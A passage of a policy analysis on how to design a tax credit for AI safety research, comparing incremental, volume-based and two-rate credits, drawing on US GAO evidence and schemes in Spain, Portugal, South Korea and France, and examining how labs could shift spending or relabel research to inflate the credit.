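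Haykel describes the $10 million as a portion of Matrix's income that becomes exempt from tax. At a 21% tax rate, that exemption would save Matrix only $2.1 million, or 5.25% of its qualifying spending, about a fifth of the proposed 25%. The explainer offers the exemption only as an example of how the credit could reduce a lab's tax, and the original proposal calls for a 25% credit. A bill would have to specify whether the incentive is a credit or an exemption, as well as how the growth condition works.

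### Paying two rates

A two-rate credit pays a low rate on all qualifying spending and a higher rate on spending above a base. It has no threshold at which a lab gains or loses the whole credit. If Matrix earned 5% on all its research spending and another 15% on anything above last year's $40 million, it would receive $2 million for spending $40 million and $2.02 million for spending $40.1 million.

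If the base is correctly set at $100 million, the same rates would cost $7 million for the lab that raises its research spending from $100 million to $110 million when an extra dollar earns 20 cents, with $5.5 million coming from the 5% rate and $1.5 million from the 15% rate. Each dollar of lost revenue would produce $1.43 of new research, compared with 45 cents under a 20% volume-based credit and $5 under a 20% incremental credit. A volume-based credit costing the same $7 million could have a rate of only about 6.8%. If new research rises in proportion to the rate, that credit would produce about $3.4 million of new research instead of $10 million.

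The extra cost over an incremental credit may be worth accepting because the base may be wrong. The next table keeps the earlier assumption that an extra dollar of safety research is worth steadily less to the lab as it spends more, falling from $1 when it spends $100 million to 80 cents when it spends $110 million.

| Base | 20% above the base: cost | New research | 5% plus 15% above the base: cost | New research |
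|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $6 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $10 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| $108 million | None | None | $5.1 million | $2.5 million |

With a base of $108 million, the two-rate credit still takes 5 cents off each dollar the lab spends, so the lab expands until another dollar is worth only 95 cents to it. The low rate therefore preserves some incentive if the base is set too high. If the base is correct, this protection costs $5 million a year in windfall, which is a lot to pay if Congress expects to set the base reasonably well.

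A two-rate credit is still weakened if its base rises with a lab's own spending. If the base is last year's spending, the 15% bonus is worth only about 1% to a lab that keeps growing, and the lab's marginal rate is about 6% instead of 20%. A fixed base avoids this. Italy's incremental credit, which began in 2015, applied to research spending above a firm's average for 2012 to 2014, according to *How Effective Are R&D Tax Incentives?*, a study of OECD countries by Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues.

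### Hybrids in Spain, Portugal and South Korea

Governments have been moving away from growth-based credits for some time. *A Study on R&D Tax Incentives* (Straathof, Gaillard-Ladinska and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 33 countries for the European Commission and found only seven with an incremental incentive, usually alongside a volume-based one. It also found that incremental schemes cost more to administer. A two-rate credit would have the same added cost, because the tax office still has to check the base from which growth is measured.

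Spain has one of the clearest surviving examples, a credit of 25% on research spending and 42% on the part above the firm's average for the previous two years, according to Forvis Mazars' *General overview of the innovation incentives*. It adds 17% of the cost of staff who do only research. A firm that averaged €100 million and now spends €110 million would receive €29.2 million, before the staff supplement.

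However, the 42% rate overstates the reward for growth. Another euro of research this year raises the firm's average by 50 cents in each of the next two years, which cuts its credit by 8.5 cents each year. At the same 6.82% interest rate, a firm that stays above its average has a marginal rate of about 27%, barely above the 25% it would earn with no bonus, so Spain's bonus mostly gives growing firms their money sooner.

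Portugal's SIFIDE II scheme is more generous. Its 2019 parameters, collected by Appelt and colleagues, include a 32.5% rate on all research spending and another 50% on growth over the two-year average, with a €1.5 million limit on the incremental part. Past that limit, an additional euro of growth earns 32.5 cents instead of 82.5. The limit makes the bonus almost irrelevant to a company that adds €50 million of research spending, though the bonus is large for a small company that hires a few researchers.

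Portugal revised the scheme in August 2026 and extended it through the end of the year by decree-law, according to PwC's *Significant developments* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *SIFIDE II* reports that, for companies taxed as a group, the incremental rate and its limits now apply to the increase in their combined spending. This should stop a group from creating apparent growth by moving a research team between subsidiaries. A safety credit would need a similar rule, since several AI labs belong to larger corporate groups.

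South Korea lets companies choose between a volume-based credit and an incremental one for general research. A large company can claim up to 2% of its current spending or 25% of the increase over the previous year, while a small or medium-sized one can claim 25% of current spending or 50% of the increase (PwC, *Korea, Republic of*, 2026). At these rates, a large company does better with the incremental option once its research spending grows by about 9% in a year, while a small or medium-sized one would have to double its spending for the two options to be worth the same.

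Korea's growth condition works differently from the American proposal's. A company can use the incremental option only if its research spending last year exceeded its average for the previous four years. If it fails this test, it can still claim the volume-based credit, so it doesn't lose all support over a small shortfall.

In Korea, an AI company's credit depends far more on the category of its research than on growth in its research spending. Korea has classed AI as a national strategic technology, effective for spending from January 2025, and medium-sized and large companies can now receive a credit of up to 40% of their spending on research in that category, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Training Data Now Eligible for Tax Credits*. Moving a project from the general category to the strategic one could raise a large company's rate twentyfold. Safety research would benefit only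 if it fell within the technologies the government lists.

Korea's separate credit for investment in equipment is a true two-rate credit, but a limit can reduce the bonus. Companies earn a basic rate on all qualifying investment and another 10% on the part above their three-year average, but the bonus can't exceed twice the basic credit. For ordinary equipment, a large company's basic rate is 1%. Once its investment is 25% above the average, the limit applies and each additional won of investment earns a 3% credit instead of 11%. For AI data centres, Asia Business Daily reports a basic rate of 15% for large companies. The limit has no effect there because it equals 30% of total investment, and the bonus is always less than 10% of that total.

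### Caps and tiers

Many governments control the cost of a research credit by limiting the spending it covers or by paying a lower rate above a threshold. Both approaches favour firms with smaller research budgets. Appelt and colleagues note that Norway caps eligible spending and Canada reduces its support above a threshold. Canada also limits cash refunds to eligible small and medium-sized firms, according to the OECD's *R&D tax incentives continue to outpace other forms of government support* (2025).

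A large lab that would exceed the cap anyway has a marginal rate of zero, as in the earlier example of a $10 million cap, so the whole payment is a windfall. The payment might still affect where the lab does its research, because that decision depends on the total credit.

France's research tax credit was purely incremental until 2004, when it changed to 5% of all research spending plus 45% of the growth in that spending. The government changed the rates to 10% and 40% in 2006, then dropped the growth element in 2008. Since then, the credit has been 30% of the first €100 million of a company's research spending and 5% of the rest, so companies that spend more than €100 million get a lower average rate. *Le crédit d'impôt recherche en 2023* (2025), from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, still lists the 30% rate and the €100 million threshold.

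Under these rules, a company that spends €150 million on research receives a credit of €32.5 million, but spending another euro earns it only 5 cents more. A flat 5% credit would provide the same marginal incentive at a cost of €7.5 million.

In *Amendement N°I-2559*, French legislators Bruneau, Castellani and colleagues (2025) proposed abolishing the 5% tier. They called the rate too low to encourage research and estimated that abolishing it would save €500 million a year, but they withdrew the amendment before debate. They were right that 5% is a weak incentive, but it is the only part of the credit that rewards additional research by a company well above the threshold. Abolishing it would remove that incentive while leaving the company with €30 million a year from the higher rate.

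Left-wing and green groups in the Assemblée nationale proposed going further by halving the €100 million threshold as well as abolishing the 5% tier. They also wanted the threshold to apply to a whole corporate group. It now applies to each company, so a group with three research subsidiaries can receive the 30% rate on up to €300 million. A narrower proposal from Pirès Beaune, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° CF122*, would have covered only the first €20 million of research, but it failed in January 2026.

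The French credit would give a large lab more reason to increase its research spending if the two rates were reversed. A credit of 5% on the first €100 million and 30% above it would pay the company with €150 million of research €20 million instead of €32.5 million, but another euro of research would earn it 30 cents instead of 5. This would be a two-rate credit with the same base for every firm. Small firms would receive much less, since a start-up spending €10 million would get €500,000 instead of €3 million. Congress could avoid that by setting separate schedules for large and small companies, as Korea does, and giving only small firms the high rate on all their spending.

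## Whether a base makes public money buy more research

Economists judge a research credit by its *additionality ratio*, which is the new research the credit causes divided by the revenue the government gives up. The ratio depends partly on the *user-cost elasticity*, the percentage by which firms increase their research when its after-tax cost falls by 1%. GAO multiplies this elasticity by the marginal rate to get the percentage increase in research. It applies that percentage to the research firms would have done anyway, then divides the result by the lost revenue. These steps come to roughly:

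> Additionality ratio = user-cost elasticity × (marginal rate ÷ average rate)

Under a flat credit the marginal and average rates are equal, so the ratio is close to the elasticity, though Rao and Simcoe note that the ratio is always slightly lower. A base improves on a flat credit only if it keeps the average rate below the marginal rate. If the marginal rate is 10% and the average rate is 5%, each dollar of lost revenue buys about twice as much research as it would under a flat credit.

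Economists disagree about the elasticity, but both rates follow from the credit's formula and a firm's spending.

### What another dollar earns

When the base is the full average of the previous three years' research spending, as in 1981, a growing firm that spends another dollar on research later loses as much credit as it gains. At a 20% rate, it gains 20 cents now and loses 6.7 cents in each of the next three years. At 5% interest, those losses are worth 18.2 cents today, so the marginal rate is 1.8%.

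The same reasoning gives a general formula for a firm that stays above its base:

> Marginal rate = headline rate × (1 − *s* × *v*)

Here *s* is the share of the three-year average used as the base, and *v* is the average value today of a dollar due in one, two and three years. In this example *s* is 1, while under the ASC it is one-half. At 5% interest *v* is 0.908, so the ASC's marginal rate is 14% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.908), or 7.6%.

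A firm that needs cash urgently gets more out of the early payment, as the table shows.

| Interest rate | 20% above the full three-year average | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 7.0% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 9.1% |

The regular credit avoids this problem for most established firms, but it becomes a flat 10% credit once a firm's research spending exceeds twice its base, because the minimum base then applies. The fixed-base percentage can't exceed 16%, so this happens to any firm that spends more than 32% of its average receipts on research, as many AI start-ups probably do.

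These rates leave out the reduction that prevents firms from claiming both a full credit and a full deduction. The figures published by GAO and the Treasury include it. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, the reduction turns a 20% rate into 13% and the ASC's 7.6% into 5%. It shrinks marginal and average rates by the same proportion, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

### Bursts, dips and expiry dates

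The formula assumes that the firm earns a credit every year. If a firm spends less than its base this year but expects to spend more than its base in each of the next three, its marginal rate is negative, as it was for some firms under the 1981 credit. At 5% interest, the rate is about minus 18% under the 20% credit with a full-average base and minus 6% under the ASC.

An ASC firm gets into this position only if it cuts its research to less than half its recent average and then recovers. A lab might spend $100 million a year on safety, drop to $40 million while its engineers prepare a product launch, and plan to return to $100 million. Under an ASC-style safety credit, another $1 million of safety research during the launch year would cost the lab about $64,000 in later credits. If the base were the full average, even a small dip would put a firm in this position. In GAO's simulations, raising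 the ASC's base from half the three-year average to 75% or 100% of it gave many more firms negative rates.

A temporary increase has the opposite result. Suppose a lab with a steady $100 million budget spends $130 million for one year and then returns to $100 million. A 20% credit above the full average pays it $6 million. Its base then rises to $110 million for three years, but the lab loses nothing because it would have earned no credit on a steady budget anyway. This design therefore pays the full 20% for a single large project and very little for continual growth, so it is a poor fit for safety work that needs a permanent team.

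Blandinières and Steinbrenner (2021), in *How Does the Evolution of R&D Tax Incentives Schemes Impact Their Effectiveness?*, cite the European Commission's 2014 study as saying that an incremental credit creates a related distortion by leading firms to raise research spending gradually when they might otherwise make one large investment. Firms have little reason to do this if the increase is permanent. At a 20% credit rate, a lab that goes from $100 million to $130 million in one step collects $12 million over the following years. A lab that takes three equal steps collects the same amount, but later. Gradual growth pays better if the credit has a minimum base and the single step would more than double the lab's spending.

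The later losses also disappear if the credit expires before they occur. If a safety credit lasted three years and had a 20% rate and a full-average base, a growing lab's marginal rate would be 7.6% in the first year, 13.7% in the second and 20% in the third. But the lab would have to believe that the credit would expire on schedule. Congress had extended the supposedly temporary research credit 13 times by 2009, according to GAO.

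### Growing and shrinking budgets

A credit with a moving-average base costs the government more when firms grow faster, because their average past spending is a smaller share of current spending. For a firm growing at a constant pace, the ASC's average rate follows the same formula as its marginal rate, with the growth rate in place of the interest rate. The formulas match because last year's budget is this year's divided by one plus the growth rate, just as the present value of a dollar due next year is a dollar divided by one plus the interest rate.

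The average rate therefore exceeds the marginal rate whenever research grows faster than the interest rate. The base then makes the credit less efficient than a flat one. The table compares the two at 5% interest.

| Change in spending each year | ASC average rate | ASC marginal rate | Cost of a flat credit with the same marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 12.0% | 7.6% | 36% less |
| Grows 20% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 16% less |
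| Grows 5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | The same |
| Constant | 7.0% | 7.6% | 9% more |
| Falls 10% | 5.3% | 7.6% | 44% more |
| Halves | None | None | Not comparable |

The ASC saves money on firms with steady or slowly falling research budgets but wastes it on the fastest-growing firms. A firm that cuts its research spending by more than about 28% a year falls below the base and gets no credit, whereas a flat credit would still give it some reason to cut more slowly.

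A higher base does not solve this for a growing lab. In the earlier example, a lab's safety spending doubled each year from $12.5 million to $100 million. A 20% credit on spending above the lab's full three-year average would pay $14.2 million in the final year, or 14.2% of that year's spending, but the marginal rate would be 1.8%. A flat 1.8% credit would provide the same incentive at about an eighth of the cost. The 1.8% marginal rate assumes that the lab expects to stay above its base for three more years, which is reasonable for a lab that is growing rapidly.

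A fixed base performs much better. If the same lab had a permanent base of $50 million, it would still earn the full 20 cents on each additional dollar of research, but its credit on $100 million of spending would average only 10%. Each dollar of revenue would buy about twice as much research as under a flat credit. The advantage would shrink as the lab grew, since the average rate would reach 15% at $200 million of spending and 17.5% at $400 million. But a fixed base never does worse than a flat credit with the same headline rate, as long as the lab spends more than the base.

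### What the base saved in 2005

The general research credit can be used to test this arithmetic, because many firms in 2005 still had a fixed base high enough to affect their credit. GAO used tax returns to estimate their marginal and average credit rates.

| How firms claimed in 2005 | Share of qualifying spending | Marginal rate | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular credit, base above the minimum | 31.5% | 13% | 4.1% |
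| Regular credit, minimum base | 43.2% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| The 1996 alternative credit, since repealed | 24.6% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The marginal rates in the table apply to firms that could use their credits immediately. GAO estimated that the overall marginal rate was between 6.4% and 7.3% after accounting for firms that had to wait.

The higher figure corresponds to a revenue cost of $5.8 billion on $130.9 billion of qualifying spending, an average rate of about 4.4%. A flat credit would have needed a rate of 7.3% to provide the same incentive and would have cost about $9.6 billion, so the base saved close to $4 billion that year. Nearly all the saving came from the firms in the first row, whose marginal rate was more than three times their average rate.

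GAO calculated that each dollar of lost tax revenue bought about 80 cents of new research if the elasticity was 0.5, $1.55 if it was 1, and $2.90 if it was 2. It didn't estimate the elasticity itself, but it could still rank designs, because a design that gives firms the same marginal rate for less revenue buys more research per dollar whatever the elasticity is.

Even in this relatively good year, most claimants received large windfalls. GAO concluded that more than half of the credit paid to firms with the minimum base went to research they would have done anyway. Under its most favourable assumptions, the credit accounted for less than 15% of those firms' research.

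### How the saving disappeared

To estimate the effect of introducing the ASC, GAO assembled a panel of the largest claimants, just over 100 corporations that accounted for about half of all research credits. It reconstructed their spending from 2000 to 2004, adjusting for mergers and spin-offs, and recalculated their credits for 2003 and 2004 under different rules. It assumed each firm would choose the formula that gave it the largest credit. GAO cautions that these corporations aren't representative of all claimants, though it saw no sign that data on the rest would have changed its conclusions.

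At a 4% interest rate, the ASC lowered the panel's average marginal rate from 7.4–8.3% to 5.6–6.3%. It also raised the revenue cost by 17–29%. On the firms' original 2003 returns, the marginal rate fell by 21% and the cost rose by 20%, so each dollar of forgone revenue bought about a third less incentive.

This happened because firms could choose between formulas. Firms prefer the formula with the larger total credit, but the government gets the best value from a high marginal rate and a small total. When the hypothetical company with $3 billion of average receipts chooses the ASC over the regular credit, the government pays almost twice as much and the company has less than half the incentive to do more research.

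By 2013, this kind of switching had left little spending in the group on which the base saved money. In the Treasury figures that Rao and Simcoe reproduce, firms earning the full 13% marginal rate accounted for 3% of qualifying spending, compared with 31.5% in GAO's figures for 2005. Weighting the 2013 marginal rates by spending gives about 5.7%, which is within the 5.2% to 6.5% range of average rates that Rao and Simcoe report, so the base provided almost no extra incentive per dollar of credit.

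CRS also found in 2026 that the credit targets new research no better than a flat credit would. CRS's 8.2% estimate is higher than the Treasury's figures largely because it is the rate before the deduction rule reduces it.

GAO's 2005 figures and CRS's conclusion are therefore compatible. The base worked while firms doing a large share of the research had a fixed base above the minimum, and it stopped working when those firms outgrew their fixed base or switched to the ASC. A safety credit with a fixed base could repeat the earlier success for a few years if Congress didn't let labs choose a second formula.

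One argument for the ASC was that it gave a positive marginal rate to many firms whose old bases were too high for them to earn any credit. GAO's results don't include these new claimants because its panel was fixed. GAO expected them to lower the credit's overall value for money further, because each would have the ASC's low marginal rate and would start costing the government revenue.

### The repair that GAO proposed

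GAO recommended that Congress abolish the regular credit and give the ASC a minimum base equal to half of current spending. Abolishing the regular credit would have reduced the research bought per dollar. With only the ASC available at 14%, the panel's marginal rate fell by 17% to 32%, while revenue cost fell by only 6% to 12%. Raising the ASC's rate to 20% didn't help, because revenue cost rose by at least a quarter and the marginal rate ended up anywhere from 9% lower to 13% higher.

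GAO wanted to abolish the regular credit anyway because it distributed the incentive arbitrarily. Two firms considering equally promising projects could have marginal rates of 13% and zero because of what they spent in the 1980s. That could direct research to the wrong firms, a loss that the additionality ratio doesn't measure. A safety credit could have the same fault if it gave the largest incentive to labs that happened to have low safety budgets in the base year.

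GAO also considered updating the base only for firms whose base was badly wrong. This would have given firms near the minimum base a very strong reason not to expand their research, because a small increase could have triggered a new and much higher base.

The ASC's ordinary base is half of a firm's average past spending. The minimum base would be half of its current spending, so it would apply whenever the firm spent more than its recent average, and every growing firm would receive a credit of 7% of its current spending. For a firm whose research doubles each year, this would cut the average rate from 12% to 7% but the marginal rate only from 7.6% to 7%. The marginal rate would fall less because extra spending would no longer raise the firm's later bases and reduce its later credits. A fixed base doesn't cause those later losses, so adding a minimum base to it can halve the marginal rate.

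GAO's simulations show smaller savings, because most large firms don't grow that fast. GAO concludes in its summary that the minimum base would usually provide the same incentive while costing the government 1.5% to 18% less revenue, but the detailed results depend heavily on the assumptions. At a 4% interest rate with short delays in using credits, the minimum base saved money in every simulation. At 8% with long delays, it raised the cost in half of them. This is consistent with the formulas, in which a moving average compares better with a flat credit when interest rates are high relative to growth. A minimum base of 75% generally saved no more than one of 50%.

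Congress had adopted neither recommendation by February 2026, according to GAO. If it had adopted them, the credit would now be effectively volume-based for growing firms, much like the flat credit CRS suggests.

### What studies of other countries found

Blandinières and Steinbrenner, who cite the European Commission's study, combined earlier estimates of how research credits affect firms' spending. They found larger effects under incremental credits than under volume-based or hybrid ones, which seems to contradict the American figures.

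Blandinières and Steinbrenner used only estimates that covered a single country and period, so that they could match each one to the rules in force. Some of the studies measure how research responds to its after-tax cost. Others compare firms affected by a tax change with firms that weren't. To put the results on one scale, Blandinières and Steinbrenner converted them to partial correlation coefficients, which measure how closely research spending moves with the tax incentive after allowing for other influences.

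Volume-based and hybrid credits had significant effects when they offered small firms immediate refunds or higher rates. Effects were smaller in more recent studies, and the researchers connect this with the move away from incremental credits.

Studies of individual countries give figures in more familiar units. Rao and Simcoe list three studies of the early US credit, by Hall, Hines and Rao, along with Mulkay and Mairesse's study of France's 2008 reform and a study by Kasahara and colleagues of Japan's 2003 reform.

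| Study | Firms and years | User-cost elasticity | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | About 1,000 US manufacturers, 1980–91 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Hines | 116 US multinationals, 1984–89 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Rao | US tax return data, 1981–91 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Mulkay and Mairesse | 2,782 French firms, 1996–2007 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Kasahara and colleagues | 3,400 Japanese manufacturers, 2000–03 | 0.95 | Not listed |

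Mulkay and Mairesse's low elasticity for France isn't evidence that firms respond less to a volume-based credit, because their data end in 2007 and the French credit was incremental or partly incremental until 2008. Their assessment of the 2008 reform is a forecast. The American credit appears to have bought two or three times as much research per dollar as the French one, but both had a base in the years studied.

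Better data from after 2008 would still not easily separate the effect of dropping the base from the effect of a more generous credit, because France made both changes at once. Under the 2006 rules, the credit was 10% of all research plus 40% of growth. If the law measured growth from an average of one to three earlier years, another euro of research earned a growing company about 12 to 14 cents at 5% interest. From 2008 it earned 30 cents, up to the €100 million threshold. For a company with a steady budget, the average rate also tripled, from 10% to 30%.

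The Japanese data stop in the year of the reform, so they could capture only its first effects. The elasticity of 0.95 suggests that Japanese manufacturers responded to the price of research about as much as economists usually assume. Comparing the two designs also requires knowing how much revenue the government gave up under each set of rules, which the elasticity doesn't show.

### Why the studies seem to disagree with the arithmetic

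Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Blandinières and Steinbrenner's coefficient shows how closely research follows a credit, while CRS and GAO calculate how much incentive the credit provides for its cost. A credit can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The 1981 credit gave firms that stayed above their base a marginal rate of about 3%. Even if the elasticity were 2, that rate would have raised their research by only about 6%, while the government paid 25% of their research spending above the base.

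The period studied also matters. Blandinières and Steinbrenner say that most early tax incentives were incremental, so a study of an incremental credit is also likely to be a study of the 1980s or 1990s. Firms may have responded more strongly then for reasons unrelated to the incremental design. Rao and Simcoe note that US studies, all of which use data more than thirty years old, find larger effects than studies of other countries. They also list a study of 14 countries from 2000 to 2021, in which each dollar of lost revenue bought only 66 cents of research.

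Estimates for the same credit can also differ widely. GAO's 1989 figures imply that the early US credit bought between 14 and 36 cents of research per dollar, whereas Hall and Rao each found about $2. GAO looked only at 1981 to 1985, when doing more research raised a company's later bases and so reduced its later credits. Hall's and Rao's data run to 1991, so they include the first years of the 1989 formula, which ended that penalty. This probably explains part of the gap. Rao and Simcoe say that studies using tax records tend to find larger effects, perhaps because they measure qualifying spending more accurately, but Hall found about $2 using company accounts.

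These ratios are too inconsistent across studies to decide between the designs. A flat credit should have an additionality ratio slightly below the elasticity, so a higher ratio suggests that the base kept costs down. Hall's figures fit that pattern, but Rao's don't. Rao and Simcoe's list also includes a Dutch study of a volume-based credit with an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.8 and a ratio of 3.2 for small firms. That ratio is far above the elasticity even though the credit had no base.

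The mix of firms can also hide the effect of a rule on the largest ones. Blandinières and Steinbrenner find that caps don't make credits less effective, even though a firm above a cap earns no credit on an additional dollar of research. One possible explanation is that most firms in the underlying studies spend less than the cap. If so, the result would be a poor guide to a safety credit claimed mainly by a few very large labs.

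One weakness of this arithmetic is that it assumes managers count the credits they will lose in later years. A research director with a one-year budget might look only at the headline rate and treat the ASC as a 14% credit. For a firm with steady spending, whose average rate is 7%, each dollar of lost tax revenue would then buy twice as much research as under a flat credit. Even for a firm that doubles its research every year, the ASC would buy about 17% more research per dollar. This could be one reason why incremental credits look better in studies of firms' actual behavior than in calculations of how firms should respond.

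Managers may also pay less attention to a credit they can't easily predict. Hall (2019), in *Tax Policy for Innovation*, asks of any tax incentive whether the people making decisions will notice it and how much accounting it requires. An incremental credit requires more accounting than a volume-based one. A capable tax department at a large AI lab would probably work out the later losses, but it might not explain them to the people who hire safety researchers.

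### Why governments dropped the base anyway

Hall observes that incremental credits can be cheaper than volume-based ones, but that several countries, including the United States and France, abandoned or greatly modified them. Her explanation, which agrees with the arithmetic, is that a base built on a firm's own past spending greatly weakens the incentive. The move towards volume-based credits may therefore be evidence against that kind of base rather than against bases in general.

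Blandinières and Steinbrenner describe other motives that have little to do with how much research each dollar buys. Governments in the 1990s wanted simpler and more predictable credits, and they were competing to attract and keep high-technology companies. These companies compare the total credit each country offers, so a government trying to attract them has reason to pay for existing research as well as new work.

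Other governments chose today's popular design partly to win investment from one another. That motive is weaker for a safety credit if its purpose is to increase safety research rather than to bring laboratories into the country.

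## How firms can manipulate the base and the safety label

The comparisons so far assume that labs report their safety spending accurately and don't rearrange it to suit the credit. But a lab could raise its credit without doing any more research by holding back spending in the years that set its base, bunching its spending into alternate years, leaving safety work unlabelled until the base years are over, or moving the work to a company with no past spending. These four tactics all rely on a base or a growth condition, so they don't work under a flat credit on all qualifying spending. However, a flat credit pays a lab every year for labelling other research as safety research.

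No lab has yet had a safety credit to manipulate, so the examples use hypothetical labs and dollar figures, and the defences come from the general research credit.

### Holding back research before the credit starts

Suppose Congress announces in 2027 that, for five years starting in 2028, labs will receive a 20% tax credit on safety spending above their 2027 level. A lab that postpones $10 million of safety experiments from 2027 to 2028 lowers its base by $10 million, which adds $2 million to its credit in each of the five years as long as its spending stays above the base. The postponed experiments earn another $2 million when the lab runs them in 2028, so the lab collects an extra $12 million for delaying $10 million of research.

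A fixed base is the most vulnerable to this because one year's spending affects every later credit. If the base were instead the average of the previous three years' spending, the same delay would be worth only about $2 million. Once that kind of credit is in effect, a lab spending above its base gains nothing by holding back spending, because it loses credit immediately and recovers the same amount over the next three years.

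Congress can keep firms from holding back safety research to lower their base by choosing a base year that ended before anyone expected the credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation published its proposal in March 2025, so a fixed base for that credit could use 2024. This approach can't protect the group's growth condition, which compares each year with the one before, or a base that Congress resets every few years. The precaution is worth taking because holding back delays safety research, while some other ways to manipulate the credit change only the paperwork.

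### Bunching research into alternate years

A lab spends $40 million a year on safety, with $25 million going to staff and $15 million to rented computing. It could keep the same staff but rent $5 million of computing one year and $25 million the next, so its total would alternate between $30 million and $50 million. The table shows its credit over two years once this pattern is established.

| Rule | $40 million every year | $30 million, then $50 million |
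|---|---|---|
| 25% of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | None | $12.5 million |
| 25% of the increase over last year | None | $5 million |
| 20% above the three-year average | None | $2.7 million |
| 20% above a fixed base of $40 million | None | $2 million |
| 14% above half the three-year average (ASC) | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |
| 10% of all spending | $8 million | $8 million |

A lab earns credit in years when its spending is above its base but pays nothing back in years when it is below. Bunching therefore increases the lab's total credit whenever it moves spending back and forth across the base. The ASC's base is only half the average, so this lab stays above it in both years and gains nothing from bunching.

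The growth condition in the first row is by far the easiest to exploit. If the lab spent $400 million on safety over ten years, it would collect $62.5 million in credits by alternating between high and low budgets, but nothing by keeping its budget steady.

Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Credit for increasing research activities*, blocks one easy form of bunching. If a firm pays a contractor this year for research to be done next year, the section counts the payment as next year's spending. A safety credit would need the same rule, preferably extended to prepaid computing. But the rule wouldn't affect a lab that actually runs its experiments in alternate years.

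The section 41 regulations also cover manipulated timing, but only among related companies with different tax years. The IRS can make such companies calculate the credit as if their tax years matched, according to CustomsMobile's *Aggregation of expenditures*, which reproduces the current text.

South Korea's growth condition would work better here because it compares last year's spending with the average for the previous four years. In each of this lab's $50 million years, last year's spending was $30 million and the four-year average was $40 million, so the lab would fail the test.

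### Changing what counts as safety research

A lab can also relabel existing work as safety research without changing the work itself. Suppose it has always spent $100 million a year on safety but has recorded half of that as product engineering. If it starts recording that half as safety when the credit begins, its safety spending appears to double. This increases the credit whenever the base is calculated from past safety spending.

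A lab can also relabel research that was never about safety. The next table shows how much extra credit this would earn under four designs. The lab in the example spends a steady $100 million a year on genuine safety research and starts to count $50 million a year of its capability research as well.

| Year | 20% above the three-year average | ASC formula | 20% above a fixed base of $100 million | 20% of all spending |
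|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $7 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $6.7 million | $5.8 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $3.3 million | $4.7 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each later year | None | $3.5 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Ten-year total | $20 million | $42 million | $100 million | $100 million |

If the base is the full three-year average, the lab gains from relabelling only until the base catches up. To keep earning an extra $10 million a year, it would have to relabel $67 million in the second year, $89 million in the third and $119 million in the fourth. This supports the French minister's argument that firms can't sustain an overstatement under an incremental credit.

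A lab that falsely labels other research as safety research will keep receiving a volume-based credit for as long as it keeps the label. The same is true of an incremental credit with a fixed base, because the falsely labeled spending is never added to the base. This is a serious weakness of the fixed-base design, which otherwise gives good value for money.

If increasing safety spending earns a firm a credit on all of that spending, not just the increase, the firm has even more reason to relabel other research as safety research. Matrix, the developer in the Americans for Responsible Innovation example, would need to relabel only $100,000 of other research to exceed last year's $40 million and collect a credit of about $10 million.

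### How much relabelling to expect

The best-known estimate of relabelling comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021), a study of a Chinese tax break with thresholds of this kind. At each threshold, or "notch", a small increase in reported research produces a jump in the tax benefit. Firms just below a notch have the most to gain from calling other expenses research, so the researchers looked for relabelling among firms near the notches.

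According to Rao and Simcoe's summary, the study estimated that firms had relabelled about a quarter of the research they reported. It also found that the policy made firms more productive, and that its benefits would exceed its costs under reasonable assumptions about spillovers. So a credit can be worth having even if firms relabel a lot of spending.

Rao and Simcoe consider a quarter a likely upper bound for countries with weaker tax incentives and stronger auditing. They also cite a study by Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe of small firms in Canada, where the credit is volume-based. That study used a similar approach and could not reject the possibility that there was no relabelling. Its result suggests that the Chinese figure isn't typical, though it doesn't prove that Canadian firms were honest.

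The upper bound is less reassuring for a safety credit. The United States probably has stronger auditing than China did, but its auditors have no experience deciding what counts as safety research. A 25% credit that depends on spending more than last year would also create a strong incentive with a large notch.

Relabelling on the Chinese scale would do the most damage to a well-designed incremental credit. The lab in the earlier comparison does $110 million of safety research, $10 million of it because of a 20% credit. If a quarter of the spending it reported was relabelled work, it would report about $147 million.

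| 20% credit | Cost with honest reporting | New research per dollar | Cost with relabelling | New research per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all spending | $22 million | $0.45 | $29.3 million | $0.34 |
| Above a correct fixed base of $100 million | $2 million | $5.00 | $9.3 million | $1.07 |

The incremental credit still performs better, but its advantage falls from elevenfold to about threefold. The extra cost is $7.3 million in both rows because all the relabelled spending is above the base.

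### Correcting the base years

Section 41 guards directly against late labelling by requiring a firm to calculate its research spending in the base years on the same basis as in the current year, even if the deadline for claiming credits for those years has passed.

The Treasury regulation, published by FindLaw, gives the example of a company that claims a type of cost for the first time in 2001. The company must add similar costs from 1984 to 1988 to its base. In another example, the rule helps the company. The legal definition of research changes in 1986, and the company removes older costs that no longer qualify, which cuts its base-period research costs by about 6%. The IRS's *Alternative Simplified Credit Under Section 41(c)(5)* (2011) applies the same principle to the three earlier years in the ASC.

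Under such a rule, the lab that used to record half its safety work as product engineering would have to add $50 million to each base year, raising its base from $50 million to $100 million. A 20% credit on spending above either a fixed base or the full three-year average would then pay it nothing. The lab that relabelled capability research would also get nothing from these credits if it had done similar research in the base years. Under the ASC formula, that lab would lose the larger payments in the first three years but would still gain $3.5 million a year from the false label.

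The consistency rule is the most useful part of section 41 for an incremental safety credit to copy. A volume-based credit does not need the rule because it has no base to correct. The rule does little to stop a lab from relabeling a new capability project as safety research, because the lab can say it did nothing similar in the base years.

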